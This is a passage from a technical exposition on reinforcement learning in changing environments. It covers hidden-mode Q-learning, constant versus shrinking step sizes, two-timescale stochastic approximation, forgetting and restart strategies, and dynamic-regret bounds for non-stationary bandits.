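Under a green lamp, the average reward is therefore 0.892 for action 1 and 0.108 for action 2. Q-learning converges to values of 8.92 for action 1 and about 8.14 for action 2, and these values are swapped under a red lamp. An agent that follows the lamp earns an average reward of 0.892 per step, 78% more than the formula's maximum for any policy.

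The proof wrongly assumes that the next visible state and the next mode are independent given the current visible state. The current mode influences both, because it sets the next colour of the lamp and usually persists. The proof of convergence for a fixed policy also treats the current state and the current mode as independent.

The formula is correct in two special cases. In one, the environment draws a new mode at every step, regardless of the last one. In the other, the modes change only the rewards, so the visible state carries no information about them. The formula is also a good approximation when modes barely persist. For example, if the payoffs swapped with probability 0.4 per step, following the lamp would earn 0.58.

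Amiri and Magnússon's experiment was very unlikely to reveal the problem. They simulated a radio that chose among 11 frequency bands while the channel moved between four hidden conditions. The estimates settled close to the predicted values, but an excellent channel stayed excellent with a probability of only 0.44, and a good one stayed good with a probability of 0.10. A test with long-lasting conditions would have been much more informative.

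Convergence itself survives, to a different average. Singh and colleagues had already proved that, with a fixed exploration policy that tries everything, Q-learning converges to the table for an MDP with

R̄(s, a) = Σ_e w(e | s, a) R_e(s, a) and P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_e w(e | s, a) P_e(s′ | s, a)

where w(e | s, a) is the long-run probability that the hidden factor is e, given the state the agent sees and the action it takes. (Their theorem is stated for POMDPs in general, and this is how it reads for switching modes.) The limits in the theorems of Kara and Yüksel and of Chandak, Shah and colleagues are averages of this kind too.

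In the shop, the two sets of weights are nearly equal. If taste alternates between long periods at 90 and at 110 and the full-shelf price is €5, the shelf is full on 71% of mornings when taste is low and 62.5% when it is high. So 53% of full-shelf mornings fall in low-taste periods, and the average takings are about €247 instead of €250.

The weights depend on how often each state occurs in each mode, which can depend on how the agent behaves while it learns. Singh and colleagues point out that Q-learning therefore loses one of its main attractions. In an MDP, the exploration policy doesn't affect the final table as long as it keeps trying every action in every state, but it can when part of the state is hidden.

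Even with the right weights, the table's values may not reflect the rewards that actually follow each observation. In an example that Singh and colleagues take from Sutton, two observations lead to the same third observation with no immediate reward. One of the two reliably leads to a reward of 2 one step later, and the other doesn't. One-step updates give both the same value because they use only the immediate reward and the entry for the next observation.

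So "fast" has to mean two things. The hidden factor must change many times within the learner's memory for the estimates to settle. The simple weights π(e) are right only if it also changes so quickly that the visible state reveals almost nothing about it. In the lamp example, a learner with α = 0.00001 remembers about 100,000 steps, during which the payoffs swap roughly 1,000 times. That is enough for the estimates to settle, but the simple formula is still far off.

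### Shrinking steps make every recurring factor fast

With α_n = 1/n, the learner's memory grows with the length of the run. In the swapping example, x is P/n, which falls to zero for any fixed P. A hidden factor that is slow compared with the learner at the start eventually becomes fast compared with it, even though the environment changes at the same pace throughout.

Shrinking step sizes guarantee that the learner converges, but they remove almost all of its ability to respond to change. Suppose the better action switches every P = 10,000 steps, starting with action 1. The average difference in reward between action 1 and action 2 is 1 after the first 10,000 steps. It falls to zero over the next 10,000, rises to a third, falls to zero again, and so on. Because it never becomes negative, the learner always picks action 1 and is wrong half the time. With a constant step size of α = 0.001,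 it would be wrong only 7% of the time.

The same happens with any step sizes that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, because their squares can have a finite sum only if the steps go to zero. Kara and Yüksel's theorem would cover a hidden factor that completed one cycle per century, because it places no limit on how long the averages take to emerge. I therefore read a convergence theorem for a recurring hidden factor as a statement about what the learner eventually ignores. The resulting average can be very useful, as in the lamp example, or worthless, as in the swapping example.

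The exceptions are factors that never become fast, such as the taste that stayed at each level twice as long as at the previous level.

### Slow hidden factors and frozen environments

If the hidden factor changes slowly and α stays constant, the learner can track the correct table for the frozen environment as that table changes. The natural target is then the best policy for the frozen environment at each moment, and dynamic regret is the reward lost relative to that target.

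This target makes sense only if the hidden factor also changes slowly compared with how far ahead the agent plans. A frozen environment's values are calculated as if today's conditions will last. With γ = 0.9, most of the weight falls on the next ten days or so. In the shop with steadily falling taste, ignoring the future decline overstates the value of always charging €5 by less than €50 out of about €2,100. With γ = 0.999, the agent would be planning years ahead, and the values of today's frozen environment would poorly predict what it will earn.

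Planning methods use the same idea to save computation. In *Faster Approximate Dynamic Programming by Freezing Slow States*, Wang and Jiang (2024) study problems whose state has a fast part and a slow part. In one step, the fast part moves by at most some distance d, and the slow part by at most a fraction of d. They also assume that small differences in states and actions cause only limited differences in rewards, next states and optimal values.

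Wang and Jiang's method divides time into blocks of T steps. Within a block, it computes a policy as though the slow state were fixed. At the end of the block, a second, higher-level calculation accounts for how the slow state may have changed. Wang and Jiang prove that the best policy planned in blocks has exactly the same value as the best ordinary policy, so the error comes from treating the slow state as fixed. They derive upper bounds on the reward this loses.

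Freezing the slow state reduces the computation needed in the shop example. Suppose the shop can observe taste, which moves up or down by one point each day between 80 and 120. The full problem has 82 states (two shelf levels and 41 taste levels), and a typical full-shelf state has four possible successors. With taste frozen, the problem splits into 41 two-state problems that a computer can solve in parallel. Each state then has at most two successors. If a block lasts ten days and both directions are equally likely, taste typically moves about three points before the planner unfreezes it. Wang and Jiang also describe a version that needs less computation because it solves the frozen problem only for a few representative values of the slow state.

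They tested the approach on three problems. The first was allocating service among queues whose holding costs vary slowly, as they might in a data centre when electricity prices change. The second was deciding which of several machines or projects to attend to as external conditions change, and the third was bidding reductions in electricity use into a power market. The frozen-state methods found good policies with much less computation than standard planning and learning methods, including Q-learning and deep Q-networks (which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network).

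Wang and Jiang also tested the common shortcut of leaving the slow state out of the model, for example by fixing it at a constant value, and got particularly poor results. A slow factor barely changes from one step to the next, but over a long run it can cover its whole range. A shop that treated taste as always 100 would charge €5 whether taste was 80 or 120, while one that froze taste at its current value would change its price as taste moved.

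This evidence applies only indirectly to an agent that can't see the hidden factor. Wang and Jiang's planner observes the slow state, so it can look up the right frozen policy at once. A learner has to discover each change from its rewards. The slow state matters for the same reason, but the learner also loses reward during the delay.

### Building the separation into the algorithm

Sometimes the changing factor is part of the learner itself, and then the designer can choose its pace. Suppose the shop wants to find the best full-shelf price by gradual adjustment, with taste fixed at 100 and any price allowed. Average takings at price p are p(100 − 10p). The shop keeps an estimate x of how much takings rise per extra euro, which it learns from small random variations in price, and it moves the price in the direction of x:

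x ← x + α_n (observed slope − x)

p ← p + β_n x

Each update changes the other's target. The correct slope is 100 − 20p, which changes whenever the price does. If x lagged far behind, the shop could keep raising the price beyond €5 because x still reflected the slope at €4, where takings rise at a rate of €20 per euro added to the price.

Making the ratio β_n/α_n shrink to zero fixes this, for example with α_n = n^−0.6 and β_n = 1/n. The price then moves at about 6% of the estimate's pace after 1,000 steps, and at 0.4% after a million. Because the price barely changes while the estimate adjusts, x settles near 100 − 20p. The price therefore moves at a rate proportional to 100 − 20p and settles at €5.

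This is two-timescale stochastic approximation. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed such algorithms through a related differential equation. A general account comes from Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*. For a fast variable x and a slow variable y, they replace the noisy updates with two smooth equations:

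dx/dt = h(x, y), with y held fixed

dy/dt = g(λ(y), y)

Here h and g are the average directions in which the updates push x and y, and λ(y) is the point where x settles if y is held fixed. In the shop, λ(p) = 100 − 20p. If, for each fixed y, x converges to a single point λ(y) from any start, and solutions of the slow equation also converge to a single resting point y* from any start, then x_n − λ(y_n) shrinks to zero and (x_n, y_n) converges to (λ(y*), y*).

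The proof is difficult because one must first show that both variables stay bounded. According to Mahadevan and colleagues, Borkar's 1997 result assumed boundedness and also assumed that the noise at each step was independent of earlier noise. In reinforcement learning, the noise usually comes from a Markov chain, since each state affects the next. Mahadevan and colleagues prove both boundedness and convergence for this case by bounding the fast variable in terms of the largest value the slow one has reached so far.

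Actor-critic methods are the best-known use of separated timescales in reinforcement learning. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how good that policy is. Because the policy changes while the critic is evaluating it, the critic usually takes larger steps than the actor. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove convergence results for critics whose estimates are weighted sums of features. They also show that the choice of features should depend on how the actor is parameterised.

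Running the critic to convergence before each policy change would have the same effect, but the two-timescale version is more convenient because the actor can keep updating while the critic learns. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) uses nested loops of this kind to choose what an agent should keep in its state. For each candidate design, an inner loop runs soft Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning with a smoothed maximum. The inner loop converges to a definite table of Q-values for every design, even though the observations are non-Markovian, so the outer loop has a well-defined quantity to improve.

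Either the policy (the actor) or the value estimates (the critic) can adapt faster. Usually the critic is faster, and the algorithm behaves like policy iteration because it evaluates each policy almost fully before changing it. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) makes the actor faster instead. The policy is then always nearly the best one for the current value estimates, so the algorithm behaves like value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman operator. Both versions converge, and in the paper's experiments they performed about equally well in accuracy and computation.

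Separation isn't always necessary, and it may slow learning down. *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* studies pairs of updates built on contractions. When both step sizes shrink like 1/k, so that neither becomes negligible compared with the other, the mean squared error also shrinks like 1/k. With separation, the best earlier bound was 1/k^(2/3), which the paper improves to 1/k^a for any a below 1. Without contractions, pairs of updates that move at similar speeds can cycle or diverge.

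The results so far mostly describe what happens in the limit. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) bounds, with high probability, how far the fast variable is from its moving resting point at a given time. The noise in its setting comes from a Markov chain, which adds a third timescale. The chain averages out fastest, the fast variable follows that average, and the slow variable changes both the chain's transition probabilities and the fast variable's resting point.

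Kash, Reyzin and Yu (2024), in *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs*, apply separation within a single policy. They place an independent learner in each state, which sees only its own choices and the rewards that follow. To each of them, the others are a hidden factor, because the value of an action depends on what they will do later. If no learner's action probabilities change by more than c in total per step, the expected return that a learner observes differs from the value under the current policy by at most

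H(S + HA)c / (1 − γ) + 1/√T

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the length of the run, and H is the number of steps over which the learner adds up rewards. The overall guarantee also requires that every policy visits all states regularly and that the process mixes quickly.

The bound shows that slow policies make the problem manageable, but its constants are large. With two states, three actions, γ = 0.9, c = 1/√T and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10. After a million steps, H is 88 and the bound is about 234, which is too far above that maximum to be informative. The bound falls below 1 only at around a trillion steps.

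None of these theorems applies directly to an external hidden factor such as taste. Taste could play the role of the slow variable y, but the proofs require the slow variable to become ever slower relative to the fast one. A designer can arrange this for an actor by shrinking its step size, but can't control how fast taste changes. If the agent's steps shrink, taste becomes faster relative to the agent, and the agent eventually becomes the slow variable. With a constant step size, their relative speeds stay the same and some tracking error remains.

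## How fast should a learner forget, and how often should it update?

A learner with shrinking step sizes eventually fails to keep up with a moving target, so Kumar, Borkar and Shetty (2018) use a constant step size in *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents*. Some error always remains with a constant step size, because a large one lets in more noise and a small one makes the estimate lag further behind.

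### The error of a constant step size

Suppose a learner tracks a single number θ, such as the average takings at one price. Each observation y equals θ plus noise with standard deviation σ, and the update is x ← x + α(y − x). Between observations θ takes a random step with mean zero and standard deviation q, so it follows a random walk. Let e be the gap x − θ just before an observation. After the update and the next step of θ,

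new e = (1 − α)e + α × noise − step

The three terms are independent, so their mean squares add up. Once the mean squared error m has settled, it is the same before and after:

m = (1 − α)²m + α²σ² + q², so m = (α²σ² + q²) / (α(2 − α))

For a small step size α, the mean squared error is about ασ²/2 + q²/(2α). The first term comes from noise and the second from changes the learner has not yet caught up with. Their sum is smallest near α = q/σ, where it is about qσ. With σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the best step size and the mean squared error are both about 0.01. The typical error is then about 0.1, a tenth of the noise in a single observation.

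Now let θ rise steadily by v between observations. The average gap settles where e = (1 − α)e − v, so the estimate lags by v/α. (Just after an observation the lag is smaller by v, which is why the earlier example with α = 0.1 and v = 0.001 gave 0.009 instead of 0.01.) The noise term is as before, so the mean squared error is about

ασ²/2 + v²/α²

It is smallest at α = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3). With σ = 1 and v = 0.001, the best step size is about 0.016:

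| Step size | Lag | Squared lag | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 0.625 | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.391 |
| 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.16 | 0.006 | 0.00004 | 0.087 | 0.087 |

A step size ten times too small does over four times as much damage here as one ten times too large, so under steady drift, forgetting too fast is safer than forgetting too slowly.

Steady drift is much harder to track than a random walk with steps of the same size, because random steps partly cancel over the learner's memory instead of adding up. With q = 0.001, the best error for the random walk is about 0.001, a twelfth of the error for steady drift. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed, 2020) shows that this holds for a broad class of learning rules. The drift term in its error bound grows like 1/α as α shrinks if the target's steps average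 zero, and like 1/α² if they don't. A learner tuned for the random walk would use α = 0.001 and would lag by 1 under steady drift.

The same trade-off appears when the learner follows noisy gradients towards a moving optimum. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) identifies a "noise + drift" error that no step size can make arbitrarily small. If drift is large enough relative to noise, the best step size is about as large as it would be without noise.

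In the shop, no single step size suits every price. Suppose full-shelf takings vary around their average by about €50 from day to day. At a price of €5, the average falls by 55 cents a day and the shop observes it about every 1.6 days, so v is about 0.9. The best step size is then about 0.11, and the typical error is just under €15. The shop tries €6 only about every 45 days, and the average falls by nearly €30 between trials. The best step size for that price is about 0.8, so the estimate depends mostly on the last observation, and the typical error is still about €55.

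### Estimates that depend on other estimates

Q-learning reacts more slowly than its step size suggests, because part of each new estimate is an old entry. With one state and one action, the update is

Q ← Q + α[r + γQ − Q] = Q + α(1 − γ)[r/(1 − γ) − Q]

The entry therefore tracks r/(1 − γ), the value that would be correct if the environment stopped changing, with an effective step size of α(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, its memory is ten times as long as 1/α. If the reward drifts by 0.001 per step and has noise of 1, the best α is 0.16 instead of 0.016. The mean squared error in the value is then about 1.2, compared with about 39 at α = 0.016.

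A general bound of this kind comes from Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*. It covers updates without a maximum over actions, such as those that evaluate a fixed policy. Write κ for 1 − γ and w for the average squared movement of the correct values per step. If the learner starts from the correct values, its average squared error is at most

ατσ²/κ + w/(α²κ²)

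where τ measures how much successive errors in the observations are correlated (it is 1 if they are independent). In the example with one state and one action, the bound is smallest at α = 0.13, where it equals about 1.9. The actual minimum is 1.2, so the bound is fairly tight here.

The bound depends on the size of the target's steps but not on their direction, so it is the same for a random walk and for steady drift of equal step size, and it has to cover the harder case. Khodadadian also proves that, for a one-dimensional target with Gaussian noise and a moderate amount of movement, no estimator can make this worst-case error scale better with noise and drift, even if it uses later observations. However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000, so the result does not determine how large the error is.

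The best step size is smaller when noise is correlated, as when bad weather depresses sales for several days running. If the correlation between successive errors is 0.9 and fades by the same factor each day, τ is 19. The best α in the bound then falls by a factor of 2.7, and the best error rises by a factor of 7. This overstates the increase in error if the correlation lasts longer than the learner's memory, because the effect of the noise then stops growing with τ.

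Learners often smooth noisy gradients with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to the next one. In *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) prove that momentum can make a learner worse at tracking a moving optimum because it keeps applying outdated gradients. This penalty grows without limit as β approaches 1. In their experiments, which ranged from drifting quadratic functions to a small neural network, momentum methods tracked worse when drift was faster or momentum was stronger, while plain gradient steps tracked comparatively well.

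The penalty for using momentum is a worst-case result and does not arise for every kind of drift. In one dimension with steady drift and small steps, standard "heavy-ball" momentum with β = 0.9 has the same lag and nearly the same noise as plain steps ten times as large. Momentum then gives no advantage, but adding it without reducing the step size makes the learner forget faster.

### Windows, discounting and restarts

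*Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes three main ways of forgetting. A sliding window uses only the last W observations and gives them equal weight. A weighted (or discounted) method gives older observations gradually less weight, as a constant step size does. A restart method periodically discards everything and starts again.

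Under steady drift, a plain average of the last W observations has noise σ²/W and a lag of about vW/2. A constant step size of α = 2/W gives almost the same noise and lag. In the example with σ = 1 and v = 0.001, the best window is 126 observations long, and its error is again 0.012. For a random walk, the best window's error is about 15% larger than that of the best constant step size.

The two methods differ more after a sudden jump. After 63 observations, the estimate with α = 0.016 has closed 64% of the gap, compared with 50% for the window. After 126 observations, the window contains no data from before the jump, while the α = 0.016 estimate is still 13% of the jump away from the new level.

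Restarting does worse for a plain average, because the estimate is very noisy just after each restart and badly out of date just before the next. With the same noise and steady drift, the best restart interval is about 320 observations, which gives an average error of about 0.028. Wang and colleagues likewise note that gradual weighting can work better in practice when change is gradual. Earlier analyses of weighted methods led to more complicated algorithms or weaker guarantees. Wang and colleagues' simpler analysis removes much of this disadvantage. For one class of MDPs, it gives a weighted method the same order of guarantee as the earlier method they compare it with.

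When an agent chooses among actions, it also matters whether old data lose weight at every time step or only when the agent makes new visits. Q-learning changes an entry only when the agent visits it. Discounted UCB, an algorithm for bandits (decision problems with actions but no states), reduces the weight of all past data at every step, including data on actions it did not take. It picks the action whose estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest. As the data on an action it has not taken recently lose weight, the bonus for that action grows, and the agent eventually tries it again. In the shop, this would help the agent notice that rising taste had made €6 the better price.

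This repeated exploration reduces reward. In *An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms*, Chen (2025) simulated recommendation and advertising tasks over 100,000 steps and found that discounted UCB kept losing reward at a constant rate. A sliding-window version recovered quickly from sudden changes. But each case had only three runs, and the two methods differed in when they forgot data as well as how. The window held a fixed number of observations of each action, however old, while discounting reduced the weight of past data at every step.

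The sudden changes also swapped the two best actions with the two worst, so the agent could detect the change from its own falling rewards. It is harder to detect that an action has improved while the agent was not choosing it, and windows that do not discard old data as time passes are less suited to this case.

In an MDP, a learner must use its window to estimate transitions as well as rewards. *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Gajane, Ortner and Auer, 2018) counts how often each action in each state led to each next state during the last W steps. The algorithm considers all MDPs that are statistically compatible with those counts and follows a near-optimal policy for the most favourable one. It computes a new policy once it has taken some action in some state as many times under the current policy as it had in the window before that policy began, so no policy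 lasts longer than W steps.

Suppose the environment jumps l times in T steps. Each jump can spoil the policy then in use and the next one, which costs at most 2W steps. A shorter window limits this loss but makes the estimates noisier. The bound on lost reward is therefore

2lW + CT/√W

which is smallest at W = (CT/4l)^(2/3), where C depends on the MDP. So if changes become eight times rarer, the window should become four times as long.

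The formula is less useful for choosing an actual window length. Its constant C includes the diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two hardest-to-connect states under the best policy for that trip. In the shop this is 2.5 days, the time needed to empty the shelf at a taste of 80 and a price of €4. If the shop runs for ten years and taste jumps once a year, the formula with 95% confidence gives a window of about 3,100 days, over eight times the interval between changes. For a bandit, *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) reports a window of 2√(T ln T / l), which comes to about 109 days here. Both formulas come from worst-case bounds, and the constants in the MDP bound are much larger.

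Restarts in reinforcement learning usually renew exploration as well as discard old data. RestartQ-UCB resets every value estimate to the highest possible value, so each action looks attractive until the agent has tried it. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) argues that this wastes information. Its partial restart raises each estimate only by the most that the correct value could have changed. If an estimate is 2 and the highest possible value is 10, RestartQ-UCB resets the estimate to 10. If changes in the environment could have added at most 0.5, the partial restart raises it only to 2.5. The partial restart needs a limit on the total change in rewards and transitions.

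### The environment changes while the agent trains

The formulas so far measure time in observations, but the environment changes in real time. If the shop could observe demand twice as often with the same noise per observation, the drift between observations would halve, and the lowest achievable mean squared error under steady drift would fall by 37%. If the agent collects no data while it computes, the drift between observations grows and so does this error.

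Lee, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that theoretical work often assumes the environment changes once per episode (one attempt at a task). The agent can then train for any length of time between episodes while the environment stays the same. In real applications, the environment changes as time passes, even while the agent trains.

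In one example, a robot has ten seconds to reach a moving box, and each policy update takes one second. If it starts an episode every second, it observes the box ten times but makes only one update between episodes. If it starts one every three seconds, it makes three updates between episodes but has only four observations for predicting where the box will go. The first schedule therefore gives a better forecast but a less trained policy than the second.

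ProST, a method by Lee, Ding and colleagues, forecasts what the environment will be like when the next episode starts and trains the policy on that forecast in the meantime. They bound its dynamic regret by the sum of two parts. As training time increases, the part due to forecasting errors grows or stays the same, while the part due to incomplete training shrinks or stays the same. ProST uses the training time that minimises the sum.

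In the simplest case, forecasting error grows in proportion to training time, and each update removes a fixed share of the remaining training error. Training should then stop when another update would add as much forecasting error as the training error it removes. The best training time falls only logarithmically as the environment speeds up. If each update removes 10% of the remaining training error, doubling the environment's speed shortens the best training time by about seven updates, regardless of how long it was before. Because the calculation minimises an upper bound, it may not give the training time that earns the most reward.

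Lee, Ding and colleagues tested a neural-network version of ProST on three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The reward for moving forward followed either a sine wave at one of five speeds or one of two real data series. ProST had the highest average return in 12 of the 15 sine-wave cases and 2 of the 6 real-data cases. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training time, because the four competing methods also differed from ProST in how they learned and whether they forecast.

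In a separate experiment, Lee, Ding and colleagues kept the environment's speed fixed and varied only the training time, comparing five settings from 38 to 190 gradient steps between episodes. The second-longest, with 152 steps, was close to the best. This supports the idea of an intermediate optimum, but five settings in one experiment give little evidence of how well the formula would predict the optimum elsewhere.

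### Does it help to stop updating?

*Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent sometimes does better if it pauses its policy updates, even when it can act and train at the same time. The paper's agent forecasts the action values for a future time, updates its policy towards that forecast for G seconds, and then holds the policy fixed for N seconds before forecasting again.

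Pausing updates could help an agent that trains on forecasts. Suppose a recommender system expects a user's preference to switch from one item to another at some unknown time today. If it keeps optimising for the end of the day, it may start recommending the second item too early. Stopping earlier leaves it with a policy that still partly suits the present. This argument does not apply to an agent that only tracks current conditions.

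The bound on dynamic regret has three parts, which come from incomplete training, forecasting errors and change in the environment. For a fixed total of G + N seconds, the training part is smallest without a pause, so the best pause in a stationary environment is zero. The part from environmental change is smallest with some pause, so the best balance in a changing environment can include one.

The benefit in that part depends heavily on how the bound counts change. At each second, it adds the change accumulated since the current phase began. If the environment changes by b per second, six seconds of continuous updating contribute

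b(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 15b

Three seconds of updating followed by three of holding contribute 3b + 3b = 6b, because the count restarts when the pause begins. The environment has changed just as much in both cases. Counted the same way, two three-second updating phases without a pause would also contribute 6b. The theorem shows that a pause can give a smaller upper bound, but not that the agent loses less reward.

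The case for pausing therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Lee, Jin and colleagues changed the rewards of simulated Swimmer and HalfCheetah robots over time and compared their forecasting agent with soft actor-critic, a standard neural-network method. The forecasting agent usually earned more reward, and updating throughout each interval did not always give the highest return. The averages cover 36 combinations of settings, but the error bars show only half a standard deviation, so small differences between update schedules are hard to judge. Another experiment supports forecasting but did not test pausing. When the goal in a grid world moved after 10,000 steps, ordinary Q-learning failed to find the best policy again, while the forecasting version found it shortly after step 15,000.

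### Relearning only when it pays

More recent work also lets the agent decide when relearning is worthwhile. In the adaptive restart method of Nonaka and colleagues, the agent compares the reward it can expect with and without a restart. It first measures how many episodes it needs to learn a good policy and how much reward it earns during that time. It then tracks its total reward over periods of the same length.

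Suppose the agent earned 200 in the learning period and 900 in its best period after that, and now earns 500 per period. With ten periods left, carrying on would bring in 5,000, while a restart would bring in 200 + 9 × 900 = 8,300, so the agent restarts. With one period left, carrying on would bring in 500 and a restart only 200, so it carries on. The rule assumes that the agent knows how much time remains and can match its best past reward again. If the environment has become permanently less rewarding, the agent may restart without gaining anything.

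Nonaka and colleagues report that, compared with RestartQ-UCB, their restart methods reduced dynamic regret by up to 74% in randomly generated MDPs and 91% in a "combination lock" problem. The lock problem is designed to make exploration difficult, so a learner that forgets everything has a hard time relearning it. The gains might be smaller where relearning is easy.

*Solve Smart, Not Often* (2025) studies a similar decision for optimisation problems that take substantial resources to solve again when their data change. If the environment changes with probability ρ at each step, and each change amounts to a fresh start, the best rule is the same as in a fixed environment with future rewards discounted by a factor of 1 − ρ per step. For example, suppose solving again subtracts 50 from the total reward, and the new solution adds 1 per step until the next change. The new solution lasts 100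 steps on average when ρ = 0.01, which makes solving again worthwhile, but only 20 when ρ = 0.05, so the agent does better to keep the old solution.

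## How much reward must be lost when total change is bounded?

An agent in a changing environment loses some reward even if it makes the best choices about how much to remember and when to restart. Theorists measure this loss as dynamic regret and ask how small it can be when the environment's total change is limited. They first answered this question for bandits, which have no states.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

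Let μ_t(a) be the average reward of action a at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a_t be the action the agent takes. Dynamic regret over T steps is

Σ_t [ max_a μ_t(a) − μ_t(a_t) ]

The benchmark takes the best action at every step. In stationary problems, theorists usually compare the agent with the best single action for the whole run, and call the difference in reward static regret. But in the earlier example, where the payoffs of two actions swap every 10,000 steps, an agent that always takes the same action has no static regret, although it is wrong half the time. *A New Algorithm for Non-stationary Contextual Bandits* (2019) explains that static regret makes sense only when some fixed policy earns a large reward.

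Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the environment by a variation budget V:

Σ_t max_a | μ_{t+1}(a) − μ_t(a) | ≤ V

Over a million steps, a budget of V = 10 allows ten jumps across the whole range from 0 to 1, or a drift of 0.00001 at every step. The changes can happen at any time and in either direction.

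One weakness of dynamic regret is that it depends on what counts as a change in an action's average reward. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin and another always gives 0.4. If the first action has a fixed average of 0.5, an agent that always takes it has no regret. But one could equally say that the first action's average jumps at random between 1 and 0. The benchmark then takes that action only when it gives 1, and averages 0.7 per step, so the same agent with the same rewards has a regret of 0.2 per step. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) makes a similar objection, using an almost stationary bandit in which even an optimal agent has a dynamic regret of about 0.1 per step.

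### The cost of restarting every W steps

Suppose the agent restarts every W steps. Its regret within each block has two parts.

The first loss comes from relearning. After W observations, an estimated average reward is still off by about 1/√W, so the agent can't reliably tell apart actions whose averages differ by less than that. Losing about 1/√W per step adds up to about √W over a block of W steps. There are T/W blocks, so the agent loses about T/√W in total to relearning.

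The other part comes from change within the block. Let V_j be the amount of change in block j. The best single action for the block is never more than 2V_j worse than the best action at any moment. If another action were ever ahead by more than that, it would be ahead throughout the block, because neither action's average reward can move by more than V_j, and it would then be the best single action itself. This part is therefore at most 2WV_j per block, or 2WV over the whole run.

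Leaving out the constant 2, the total is about

T/√W + WV

The two terms are equal at W = (T/V)^(2/3), where each equals V^(1/3) T^(2/3). With T = 1,000,000 and V = 10, a block lasts about 2,150 steps and each term is about 21,500, or 2% of the largest possible reward. In a stationary bandit, the corresponding figure is √T = 1,000. If V is eight times larger, the loss doubles and the best block is a quarter as long.

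Besbes and colleagues prove this rate for a method called Rexp3. It runs Exp3 within each block, an algorithm that chooses actions at random and gives more weight to those that have done well. Exp3's guarantee relative to the best single action holds for any sequence of rewards, so it still applies when rewards change during a block. With two actions and all the constants in the proof, the bound for this example is about 111,000 instead of 21,500.

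### Why no algorithm can improve the rate

Besbes and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound by constructing an environment that is as hard as the budget permits. They divide the run into blocks of W steps. In each block, one action drawn at random has an average reward of 0.5 + ε and the others have 0.5. If ε is about 1/√W, no agent can reliably identify the better action before the block ends, and knowledge from earlier blocks is useless. Every agent therefore loses a fixed share of ε per step.

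In the example, blocks of 2,150 steps give ε ≈ 0.0215 and 464 blocks. Changing the better action 464 times, by 0.0215 each time, uses up the budget of 10. The loss is again of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

So for a given budget, the hardest environment has many small changes rather than a few large ones. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) measures change by S, the number of times the best action changes. Its bound on lost reward is about √(T(S + 1)) for a fixed number of actions. If ten full-range jumps use up the budget of 10, the bound is about 3,300.

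Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 on two actions whose average rewards followed opposite sine waves. With a budget of V = 3 and runs of T = 3,000 to 40,000 steps, regret grew like T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. When the budget grew with the length of the run, as V = 3√T, regret grew like T^0.92 instead of the predicted T^0.83. The measured exponent was above the predicted one in every case. The experiments support the general pattern, but runs of this length are too short to confirm the exponents when change is frequent.

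### What remains when there is no noise

Relearning is expensive partly because rewards are noisy. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates this cost from the cost of checking whether other actions have improved. If the noise variance is σ² at every step, V is at least 1, and the number of actions is fixed, the best achievable regret is of order

(σ²V)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(VT)

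up to a logarithmic factor, and never more than T. The agent must know limits on both the noise and V.

The second term remains even when a single observation reveals an action's exact reward. Checking every action once per block of W steps loses about T/W reward in total, and acting on old observations loses about WV. The two losses are equal when W = √(T/V), and each is then about √(VT).

| Standard deviation of the noise | Relearning | Checking |
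|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13,600 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 0 | 0 | 3,200 |

These figures are for T = 1,000,000 and V = 10, without constants. Once noise is small, reducing it further hardly helps.

When the budget V is below 1, Zhang shows that checking loses only V√T in reward. If rewards are noiseless and the agent has tried every action once, it can permanently drop any action whose reward was more than 2V below the highest, because that action can never become the best. The remaining actions are at most 4V worse than the best, so each check loses little reward. This works only if the agent knows a valid upper limit on V.

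### Constant drift makes the loss proportional to time

The rate V^(1/3) T^(2/3) is called sublinear because, for a fixed V, it grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step falls to zero as the run gets longer. But a fixed V means that a longer run has slower change. If average rewards can move by δ at every step, the budget is V = δT, and the rate becomes

(δT)^(1/3) T^(2/3) = δ^(1/3) T

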